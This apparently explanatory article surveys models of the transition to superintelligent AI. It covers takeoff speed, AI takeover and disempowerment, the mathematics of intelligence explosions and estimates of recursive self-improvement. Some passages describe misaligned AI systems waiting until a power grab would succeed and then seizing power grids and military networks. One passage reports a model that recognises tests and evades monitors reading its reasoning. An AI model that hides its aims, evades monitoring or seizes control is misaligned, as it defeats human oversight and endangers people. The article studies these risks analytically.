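# Competing models of the transition to superintelligent AI

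## What a model of the transition must explain

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. Many people who work on AI expect one within years or decades, but they disagree about how it would arrive and what would happen to human control over the world. The transition is the period in which AI goes from a tool under human direction to something at least as capable and influential as humanity, and a model of the transition is an account of how this happens. The outcome depends heavily on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Even with good alignment, it would also depend on who decides what the system should do.

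### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human needs for them. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an error range on the last figure of 5 to 66 hours. It had reached about a human work week by November 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated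 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in the real work of OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks imply. Still, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that AI had begun to speed up AI development, with METR putting Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of its own models. The article also mentions that autonomous AI agents were behind several high-profile hacks that year.

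People who study AI risk reacted strongly, but their concerns differed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects some of their reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, now expects AI research to run away in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that AI systems emerging from a loop of self-improvement could easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict. Even in this circle, most people think such dangers are a few years off. Kokotajlo's forecast is about the pace of research, Christiano's is partly about a coup, and Cotra's is about a war that humans lose, so someone could believe any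 one of them and doubt the other two.

### Five questions

Models of the transition differ in their answers to five questions, the first of which is how fast capability rises. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or slow by how long it takes, but they disagree on the threshold. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) counts minutes, hours or days as a hard, or fast, takeoff and many months or years as a soft one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counts a jump within months as fast. A rise that takes eight months is therefore slow in one text and fast in the other, so it is safer to ask forecasters how long they expect takeoff to last than whether it will be fast.

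A model must also explain who ends up with power. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) considers two outcomes. In one, a single self-improving system keeps improving until it holds a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The paper defines this more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure to every move opponents could make. In the other outcome, which it calls multipolar, AI systems stop improving before any of them gets that far, perhaps because of a treaty, and several powers coexist. The paper does not treat this outcome as stable, since a later shift in the balance could still produce a single winner. Both outcomes centre on AI systems, but others need not. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales mentions a group of humans who use AI to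 seize power, and also a world that AI has made so complex that people can no longer understand or steer it, in which case nobody in particular holds power.

Power can pass by force, deception or consent. From here on, "takeover" means that AI systems seize control against the wishes of the people who held it, which includes force and deception but not consent. There is already some evidence relevant to deception. In its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings are far from evidence of a plan to seize control, but they do bear on whether humans would notice one.

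Some people think that handing power to AI would be harmless if humans consented to it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, that aligned AI could make better decisions, and that handing decisions to it could even increase people's effective control of their situation. Others oppose a handover on any terms. In *AI #197*, thezvi takes this view but concedes that once a superintelligence exists, very strong forces will push towards a handover, and that the known alternatives all look worse in some way. Bales also points out in a footnote that AI systems might shape what people believe and prefer. If they did, it would be hard to tell a genuine vote to hand over power from a successful deception.

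Whether people could undo the change is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. A government that lets AI run its tax system can still reverse course if it keeps the right to overrule the system, a replacement it could switch to, and a legislature able to change the arrangement. Scenarios in the literature vary considerably in how reversible they are. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 40 of them and sorted them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, ranging from failures of the kind that already happen to the extreme futures some writers fear. Of the three, writers had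 most often described bounded loss of control in concrete terms.

A model of the transition must also explain when the last chance to act comes. A slow takeoff gives people time to find and correct design flaws in early systems. A fast one gives them very little, so they would need to have solved the problem of control beforehand, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out. But the last chance could also come years before the end of a takeoff, when a company connects a system to something dangerous. Or it could pass unnoticed during a long period when nothing looks wrong and each new dependence on AI makes the next one a little harder to refuse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people could not simply respond to these slower problems as they appear. The answer depends on whether people still have the means to respond by the time the problems become visible.

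### Fast progress and sudden loss of control

How fast AI improves and how abruptly people lose control are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. People could lose control gradually even if AI improves quickly, or suddenly even if it improves slowly.

An AI takeover could be abrupt even if capability grew smoothly. Suppose capability climbs steadily for ten years, and AI systems have aims that their developers never intended. The systems can work out that an early grab for power would fail and that humans would then shut them down, so they do their jobs. In the tenth year the odds turn in their favour, and within a week they control the power grids and the military networks. Bales, writing in a different context, gives the reason for waiting. An AI system that uses force invites retaliation, and humans would retaliate with whatever other AI systems they still controlled, which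 makes a premature attempt risky. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* quotes an abstract by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that makes the same distinction, giving a sudden increase in capability and a coordinated betrayal as alternative causes of a sudden loss of control.

Now suppose that, over a single summer, a laboratory builds a system better than any human scientist. Drug trials still take years, regulators still want to see results, factories take time to build, and most firms don't know how to use the system. Social change therefore lags behind the jump in capability, and a decade later most people work much as they did before.

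Survey answers suggest that many AI researchers picture something like this lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, cites a large 2023 survey of published AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, only by 2116. These forecasts are old, and prediction markets put comparable milestones in the 2030s. Some of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions, but Sarma and colleagues note that framing can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, which is much too little to explain the whole gap.

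*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) objects to treating a rapid rise in intelligence and a catastrophe as one mechanism, and puts several thresholds between them. An AI system must become superintelligent, then gather enough knowledge to do great harm, then use that knowledge to gain control over something that matters. It can cause a catastrophe only if its knowledge and control are both sufficient, and supremacy over everyone else is a further threshold. Some of these steps can be fast or slow, and the overall speed depends on them. If a dangerous device already exists behind a thin layer of authorisation, the system needs little more than access, and catastrophe can come fast. If decisive leverage is purely digital, the system can learn and act at computer speed. If it has to invent something physical, it must wait for experiments,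 and the fast route fails however intelligent it is. On this account, people who argue about fast takeoff are arguing about which step is implausible, and it would help if they said which.

### Power over others and power to achieve one's ends

People who warn about AI often conclude that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. Bales argues that this step, though it looks obvious, needs a defence because the word "power" has two meanings here.

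Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. It need not harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He calls such power domination when it is illegitimate, and domination always has a loser because someone must be dominated. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, and having it does not require anyone else to lose. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and can do more with her life, and her patients can do more with theirs.

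The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns this second kind. Money, computing and technology help with almost any goal, so an AI system that pursues goals will probably try to get them. Concluding that humans will be disempowered requires an extra premise, and Bales looks at two candidates.

One claim that needs explaining is that AI systems will want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. For this to happen, the systems must be strong enough to control humans but still weak enough to gain from doing so. A far more capable system would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human opposition. Bales calls this range of capability the Goldilocks zone. Capability that rises smoothly should pass through the zone if it exists, but perhaps any system able to control humans would already be too capable to need them. A system might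 also pass beyond the zone and then leave alone the humans it had disempowered. Even within the zone, a system would have to gain more from force than from trade. Nations often buy the products of each other's labour because war harms even the winner, and an AI system facing armed humans with AI allies might choose trade for the same reason. Bales grants that trade can also become a means of control, but a model that relies on this must explain how.

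The other candidate is that AI systems will take what humans need. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, since a system could deprive people of land and energy without having any interest in the people themselves. It does require a system whose goals call for a lot of resources. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade in the next minute with one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first needs very few resources. The second might never have enough, so it would have a reason to seize nearly everything if it could.

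Humans could also lose in different ways and to different degrees. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, where people can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, where humanity no longer has a say in how civilisation develops. In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. These humans are neither incapacitated nor dominated, but they have lost their say over nearly everything that happens.

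Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we assume AI systems far more capable than humans, with unbounded goals, but that the arguments for assuming this are speculative, and he leaves the matter unsettled. His analysis also assumes that the systems care nothing for human flourishing, so good alignment would weaken the case further. However, a large gap in the analysis could strengthen the case. He mostly sets aside the combined effect of many systems with modest goals, though he allows that enough of them could strip an area bare, as locusts do. People would not obviously be better off in that world, even though no single system in it had unbounded goals.

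### What a model is for

Sarma and colleagues argue that planning should not wait until one model is shown to be right, because defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. They propose that governments decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans. Plans that assume a slow transition need revision if AI systems can complete several-week software projects by themselves, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Policy on work should respond to evidence of job losses, and policy on security to changes in what attackers can do.

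Which of these observations matter most depends on the model. Someone who thinks the danger lies in the speed of AI research will want figures from inside the laboratories, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Someone who thinks people will lose influence through a long series of reasonable delegations will find almost nothing about those delegations in the same report. The remedies differ too. Slowing AI research would give people more time, which helps with the first concern, but it would not change who gives AI systems their orders.

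## The intelligence explosion and the mathematics of singularity

Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it to come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems then do more of it. This is called recursive self-improvement, and the term covers everything from a model that writes part of its developers' code to a laboratory with no human researchers left. An intelligence explosion is the rapid escalation of AI capability that such a loop could cause. The loop could also give a single boost and then fade. The outcome depends on how much each round adds, how much harder the next improvement is to find, and how long a round takes.

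### Good's argument

The standard statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
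4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 looks fairly safe. If humans could design the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, as a better designer, should be able to design a better one. Because it takes a whole industry to design a computer, a single machine cleverer than any one human might still do the job worse, but enough copies of it would probably close that gap.

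Step 4 is the weak one, because machines could keep designing better machines forever without any explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. The first generation of AI researchers designs a second that performs twice as well, but the second designs a third that performs only 1.5 times as well as the second. If the gain kept halving like this, from 100 per cent to 50, 25 and so on, performance would never reach five times its starting level. Good's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that the gains do not shrink too quickly.

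The mathematician John von Neumann noticed the same two possibilities in the late 1940s, while working out how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that he thought there was a critical level of complexity. Below that level, a machine can only build machines simpler than itself, while above it each machine can build a more complex one, and the process can become explosive. He never managed to define the threshold precisely.

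Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This proviso brings the problem of alignment into his argument. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), Good had described the intelligence explosion as early as 1959. Alan Turing also thought machines would surpass people, and the timeline quotes him in 1951 expecting them to take control at some stage.

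### What Vinge and Kurzweil meant by singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time. In popular use, the word means a moment beyond which nobody can foresee the future. The popular sense owes a lot to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. For Vinge, the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered AI as one route to it, along with computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

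Vinge expected Good's loop to operate, with each intelligence creating a greater one on a still shorter time scale. But he described the result as an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve stays finite at every point in time. His claim was about the limits of foresight. He thought science-fiction writers had run into those limits first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware to stop improving because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design, leaving very powerful computers that would never "wake up".

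Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whom many people associate with the word "singularity", used it to mean a period of extremely steep progress that remains finite at every date. He expected doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and he believed that the long-run data already showed it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

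### The growth equation

It is easier to see whether a loop fades or runs away with an equation. Let A be some measure of AI capability. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. One way to understand r is to compare how long each doubling of A takes with how long the previous one took.

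- **r below 1:** each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0, A rises in a straight line, and at r = ½ it grows roughly with the square of time. A negative r makes growth slower than a straight line.
- **r equal to 1:** every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
- **r above 1:** each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, and A reaches infinity at time 1/(k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1)), where A₀ is its starting level.

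With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord illustrates this with an idea from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster, while running on those computers. When the computers double in speed, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Three doublings are complete after 3.5 years and four after 3.75. Any number of doublings would be complete by the end of year 4.

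Solomonoff's own version uses different numbers and includes spending. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years with only human computer scientists working on it, and every two years once an equally large artificial community joins them. If a year's spending at the starting prices buys an artificial community as large as the human one, his model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times longer because most of the growth comes from the feedback between artificial researchers and computing power.

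He did not believe the infinity would occur, writing that an infinity in science usually indicates that the equations stop being valid before that point. But he thought the middle budget could plausibly multiply the research community by at least 100 within those 11 years. He compared the effect to receiving a hundred years of advances, from relativity and the automobile to the hydrogen bomb and the digital computer, in a single year.

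### Researchers who get in each other's way

Solomonoff's equations assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that progress does not get harder. Economists who study research usually assume neither. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model with a drag for each, and Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work and having to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only about 40 per cent. The exponent β, above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can sustain by about 30 per cent.

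With a fixed number of human researchers, this model does not even give exponential growth. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by the growth of the population, which kept supplying more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose approach Ord follows, let A stand for the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as a human. A laboratory with an amount of computing C then has L = CA units of labour, because doubling the efficiency means that it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

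dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays roughly constant, this is the growth equation again with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next idea harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The growth rate therefore rises with each doubling if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3 and the equation has a singularity. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.9, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls with each doubling, even though AI does all the research. People who accept this model can therefore make opposite forecasts if they disagree about the values of λ and β.

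A measures efficiency here, which gives a laboratory more AI researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower limit on what could happen, since those researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Vinge's essay illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which a dog's mind runs at enormous speed. A thousand years of dog life would probably not add up to any human insight, so a model of faster thinking is of limited use for predicting the effects of better thinking.

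Solomonoff thought the equations might understate the effect. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that multiplying the capacity of one machine by n should multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n, because the parts of a machine can have complete access to each other, while human scientists can exchange ideas only through speech and writing. On this view, λ depends on how well researchers can communicate, and a large integrated AI system could have a λ above 1. Nobody has run such a system, so this remains a guess, but it is a reason to think that estimates of λ from human research may not apply to AI.

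### Faster than exponential, yet never infinite

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, any A that grows faster than exponentially also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a side effect of the form kA^r by replacing it with f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. A then outgrows every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. It reaches infinity in finite time only if the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, is finite, which is a stricter condition. Since 1/f(A) is the time A takes per unit of growth, the integral is the total time A takes to reach infinity.

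The function f(A) = A log A meets the first condition but not the second. It gives doubly exponential growth, the kind that Kurzweil expected. This could plausibly arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Their total output is then A log A. Ord admits that this case is narrow, since a little duplicated effort would slow growth to below the doubly exponential rate.

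The case becomes much wider once the mathematical model accounts for research happening in rounds. A laboratory trains an AI model, uses it to help with research, and then trains a successor. Until the successor is ready, the research proceeds at the level of the current AI model. The equations above leave out this delay, so every improvement speeds up research immediately.

For example, if r = 1.5, k = 1 and A starts at 1, the continuous equation has the solution A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at t = 2. If the system instead updates only every half unit of time, each update increases A by half of A^1.5, using its value just before the update. The first update therefore raises A from 1 to 1.5.

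| Time | Continuous model | Updated every half unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 2 | infinite | 8.8 |
| 3 | no value | 72 |
| 4 | no value | about 4,100 |

The stepped version still eventually exceeds every exponential, because A grows by a larger factor at each update. But it stays finite at every date, whatever the fixed interval between updates, because only a finite number of updates can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The two versions also differ well before t = 2, with the continuous model already almost four times higher at t = 1.5.

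### Ord's theorem

The stepped version can reach infinity only if the steps get shorter. Ord calls the time that one round takes the generation time, after the term for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. His theorem then reads:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞.

In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes split a journey into infinitely many steps. If only finitely many rounds fit into any period, A is finite at every date, however large the gains. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never passes that total, however many rounds there are. If both requirements hold, A passes every finite level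 within the finite time.

A singularity requires both that the times of the rounds have a finite sum and that the gains in A have an infinite one. If the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the times add up to infinity, though very slowly, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, the times add up to about 100 and the gains to infinity, so A becomes infinite at around time 100. Solomonoff's series meets the requirement on times because times that halve at every step have a finite sum. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a much weaker speed-up would do. The nth generation of machines can be faster in proportion to n², but a speed-up in proportion to n is not enough.

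Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can shrink generation times all the way towards zero, and this seems right. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the program that feeds it tasks and tools, within seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so an agent that changed only that would soon run out of improvements. Training a new model takes months. An infinite intelligence explosion is therefore almost certainly impossible, even if intelligence had no upper limit. Growth faster than any exponential is still possible, and Ord considers it the default when the gains feed back strongly.

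This affects which evidence to look for. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Growth that continues in this pattern never reaches infinity, although someone using the growth equation might conclude that a singularity is coming. Ten months of it would still multiply capability by 67. Doubling times can mislead too, because they can shrink towards zero even when each round of the loop takes as long as before. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether a singularity is coming, because both of his conditions concern the whole future course of the process. Near the borderline, a tiny difference changes the outcome, and the available measures of AI capability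 are rough.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. According to Ord, one of these is the length of task that AI can complete, which METR tracks. It behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. If a system became perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in METR's tests, that time would be infinite, yet the system might still be bad at learning on the job or at having original ideas. Chess shows a milder problem, which is that whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale. Programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, Elo, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether progress heads for infinity depends less on the scale, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together.

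### Software, chips and industry

The loop can run through software, chips or industry as a whole. The software loop is the quickest. AI systems find better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model, so the same chips do more. In the chip loop, AI designs better processors or better tools for making them. The industrial loop takes the longest. In the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, AI directs robots that mine materials and build factories, power stations and more robots, until human labour no longer limits output. The extra electricity and chips would in turn speed up AI research.

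The loops differ in generation time. Ord estimates that a better method for the main stage of training takes months, while a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from current manufacturing that a fully automated industry could double its output every few years or even months. The slower loops matter because software improvements must eventually level off if the hardware stays the same, and new chips and power stations would raise that limit. A takeoff could therefore begin in software, slow down, and pick up again years later. Anyone hoping to intervene would also find a software loop harder to see, because it could run inside a few existing data centres, while an industrial loop would need construction sites.

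MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive "a century in a decade", meaning as much scientific and technological progress in ten years as in a hundred years at the last century's rate. They allow for the same two drags as Jones's model, so ten times the research effort would not be enough. They calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or close to one doubling a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, or less than 1.5-fold in a decade.

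The claim does not depend on the software loop, which they give only a roughly even chance of accelerating by itself. Their cautious scenario starts when AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing for lack of power and that the loop never takes hold. Over the decade, better algorithms still make AI researchers need 10,000 times less computing to run, and companies install 1,000 times more computing for them. Together these multiply AI research effort ten million-fold. A later passage in the same text gives ten billion, which does not match the factors. The ten million-fold increase is far more than 600-fold, and it also exceeds the 10,000-fold increase they would require as a safe margin for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

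The argument can tolerate large errors in its arithmetic, but it is doubtful whether more computing and efficiency would translate into research. Slow experiments such as drug trials are the obvious obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour would design much better experiments and reuse old data. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could make up for a standstill in medicine. This second reply weakens their claim, because a decade with centuries of progress in mathematics and none in medicine might satisfy their definition, but most people would not recognise it as a century of progress. The claim is strongest for fields that need only thought and computing, and AI research is closer to these than most fields are.

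"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses a historical comparison to show why the pace of technological change would matter even if every new technology were welcome, since people would not think or negotiate any faster. If the century after 1925 had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

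### Where the curve would end

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to reach infinity. Exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the start of an S-curve, and a runaway loop should end in the same way. The standard equation for an S-curve takes exponential growth and subtracts a term that is tiny at first:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term has little effect while A is small, but as A approaches K it cancels the first term and growth stops. The same correction can apply to faster-than-exponential growth.

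Several things could set K. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Silicon chips and neural networks each have a best possible version, which may be far below what physics allows. Training data contains little about many subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words. The loop could also stall much earlier because of a weakness in the AI systems that start it, as happens in small experiments at present. Zhang and colleagues report that most self-improving systems level off after a few rounds and depend on tests written by humans to tell a real improvement from a mistake. Ord concludes that writers should not assume that an explosion ends in something all-knowing, or that every explosion ends at the same level.

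The pattern of growth would probably change before capability reached any such ceiling, because the generation time would reach its minimum first. Ord sketches the likely sequence. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Then AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential, which finally flattens out. The equations with a singularity would describe only the second stage well, while the rounds are still getting shorter.

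That stage could still last long enough to change the world, in which case an eventual limit to growth would do little to protect people before it was reached. By one rough measure that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood, which suggests that algorithms could become much more efficient. The industrial loop could also continue for a long time, since human energy use equals only about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

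The effects could be severe even if the shape of the curve did not change. Ord considers the simplest case, in which AI makes research ten times faster and does nothing else. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and work on safety, regulation and public understanding would fall behind unless it sped up too. Gaps between competitors would also widen, with a three-month lead over the nearest rival equal to two and a half years of progress at the human pace.

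## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Some observers think this is the start of the loop that Good described. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that others see a more mundane change, like the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. The answer depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up further AI research. The share of code that AI writes can't settle the question, because compilers took over writing machine code long ago and no intelligence explosion followed.

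### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

Their main tool is the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more fertiliser adds 0.3 per cent to a harvest, the elasticity is 0.3. Here the output is the rate at which researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to train a model to a given level of performance.

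Efficiency affects its own growth by two paths. Past discoveries can directly make the next ones harder by using up the easy ideas, or easier by opening up new ones. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI models, which then help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this second path the core feedback loop, and they calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of the two paths add up to more than 1.

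For example, suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 per cent. The core loop has a strength of 0.6. If the direct path has a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.9, and growth slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips. If the direct path has a strength of 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. The total plays the same role as the exponent in the growth equation, but Cunningham and colleagues allow it to change over time. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct path alone is well below 1, so any acceleration in AI would have to come mainly from the core loop.

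### Fifteen per cent a point

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They also rearrange the condition so that three numbers must multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
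- **The response of capability to efficiency** comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing. It is about 6.5 on the scale they use.
- **The response of research effort to capability** is the number for which they have almost no direct evidence.

The last number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

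They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent a point. The estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff who answered a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded, while 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

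Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The staff were judging their own productivity, and research needs more than human labour. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would come to only about 4 per cent per point.

Other errors could run in the opposite direction. The estimate is an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold, even though the average would be unchanged. The threshold could also be too high. The threefold annual improvement in algorithms covers only the main stage of training, and Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year for the whole process. Using that figure and changing nothing else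 lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate.

However, research effort may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on the share of laboratories' research budgets spent on running AI. The calibration is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for showing whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

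A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9 per cent a point, the three numbers multiply to a little under 0.6, so each gain in efficiency eventually produces a further gain more than half as large, which produces another in turn. If the loop kept this strength and outside inputs grew steadily, the model implies that algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without the loop. Progress would still depend on companies adding people and chips.

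### What the laboratories report

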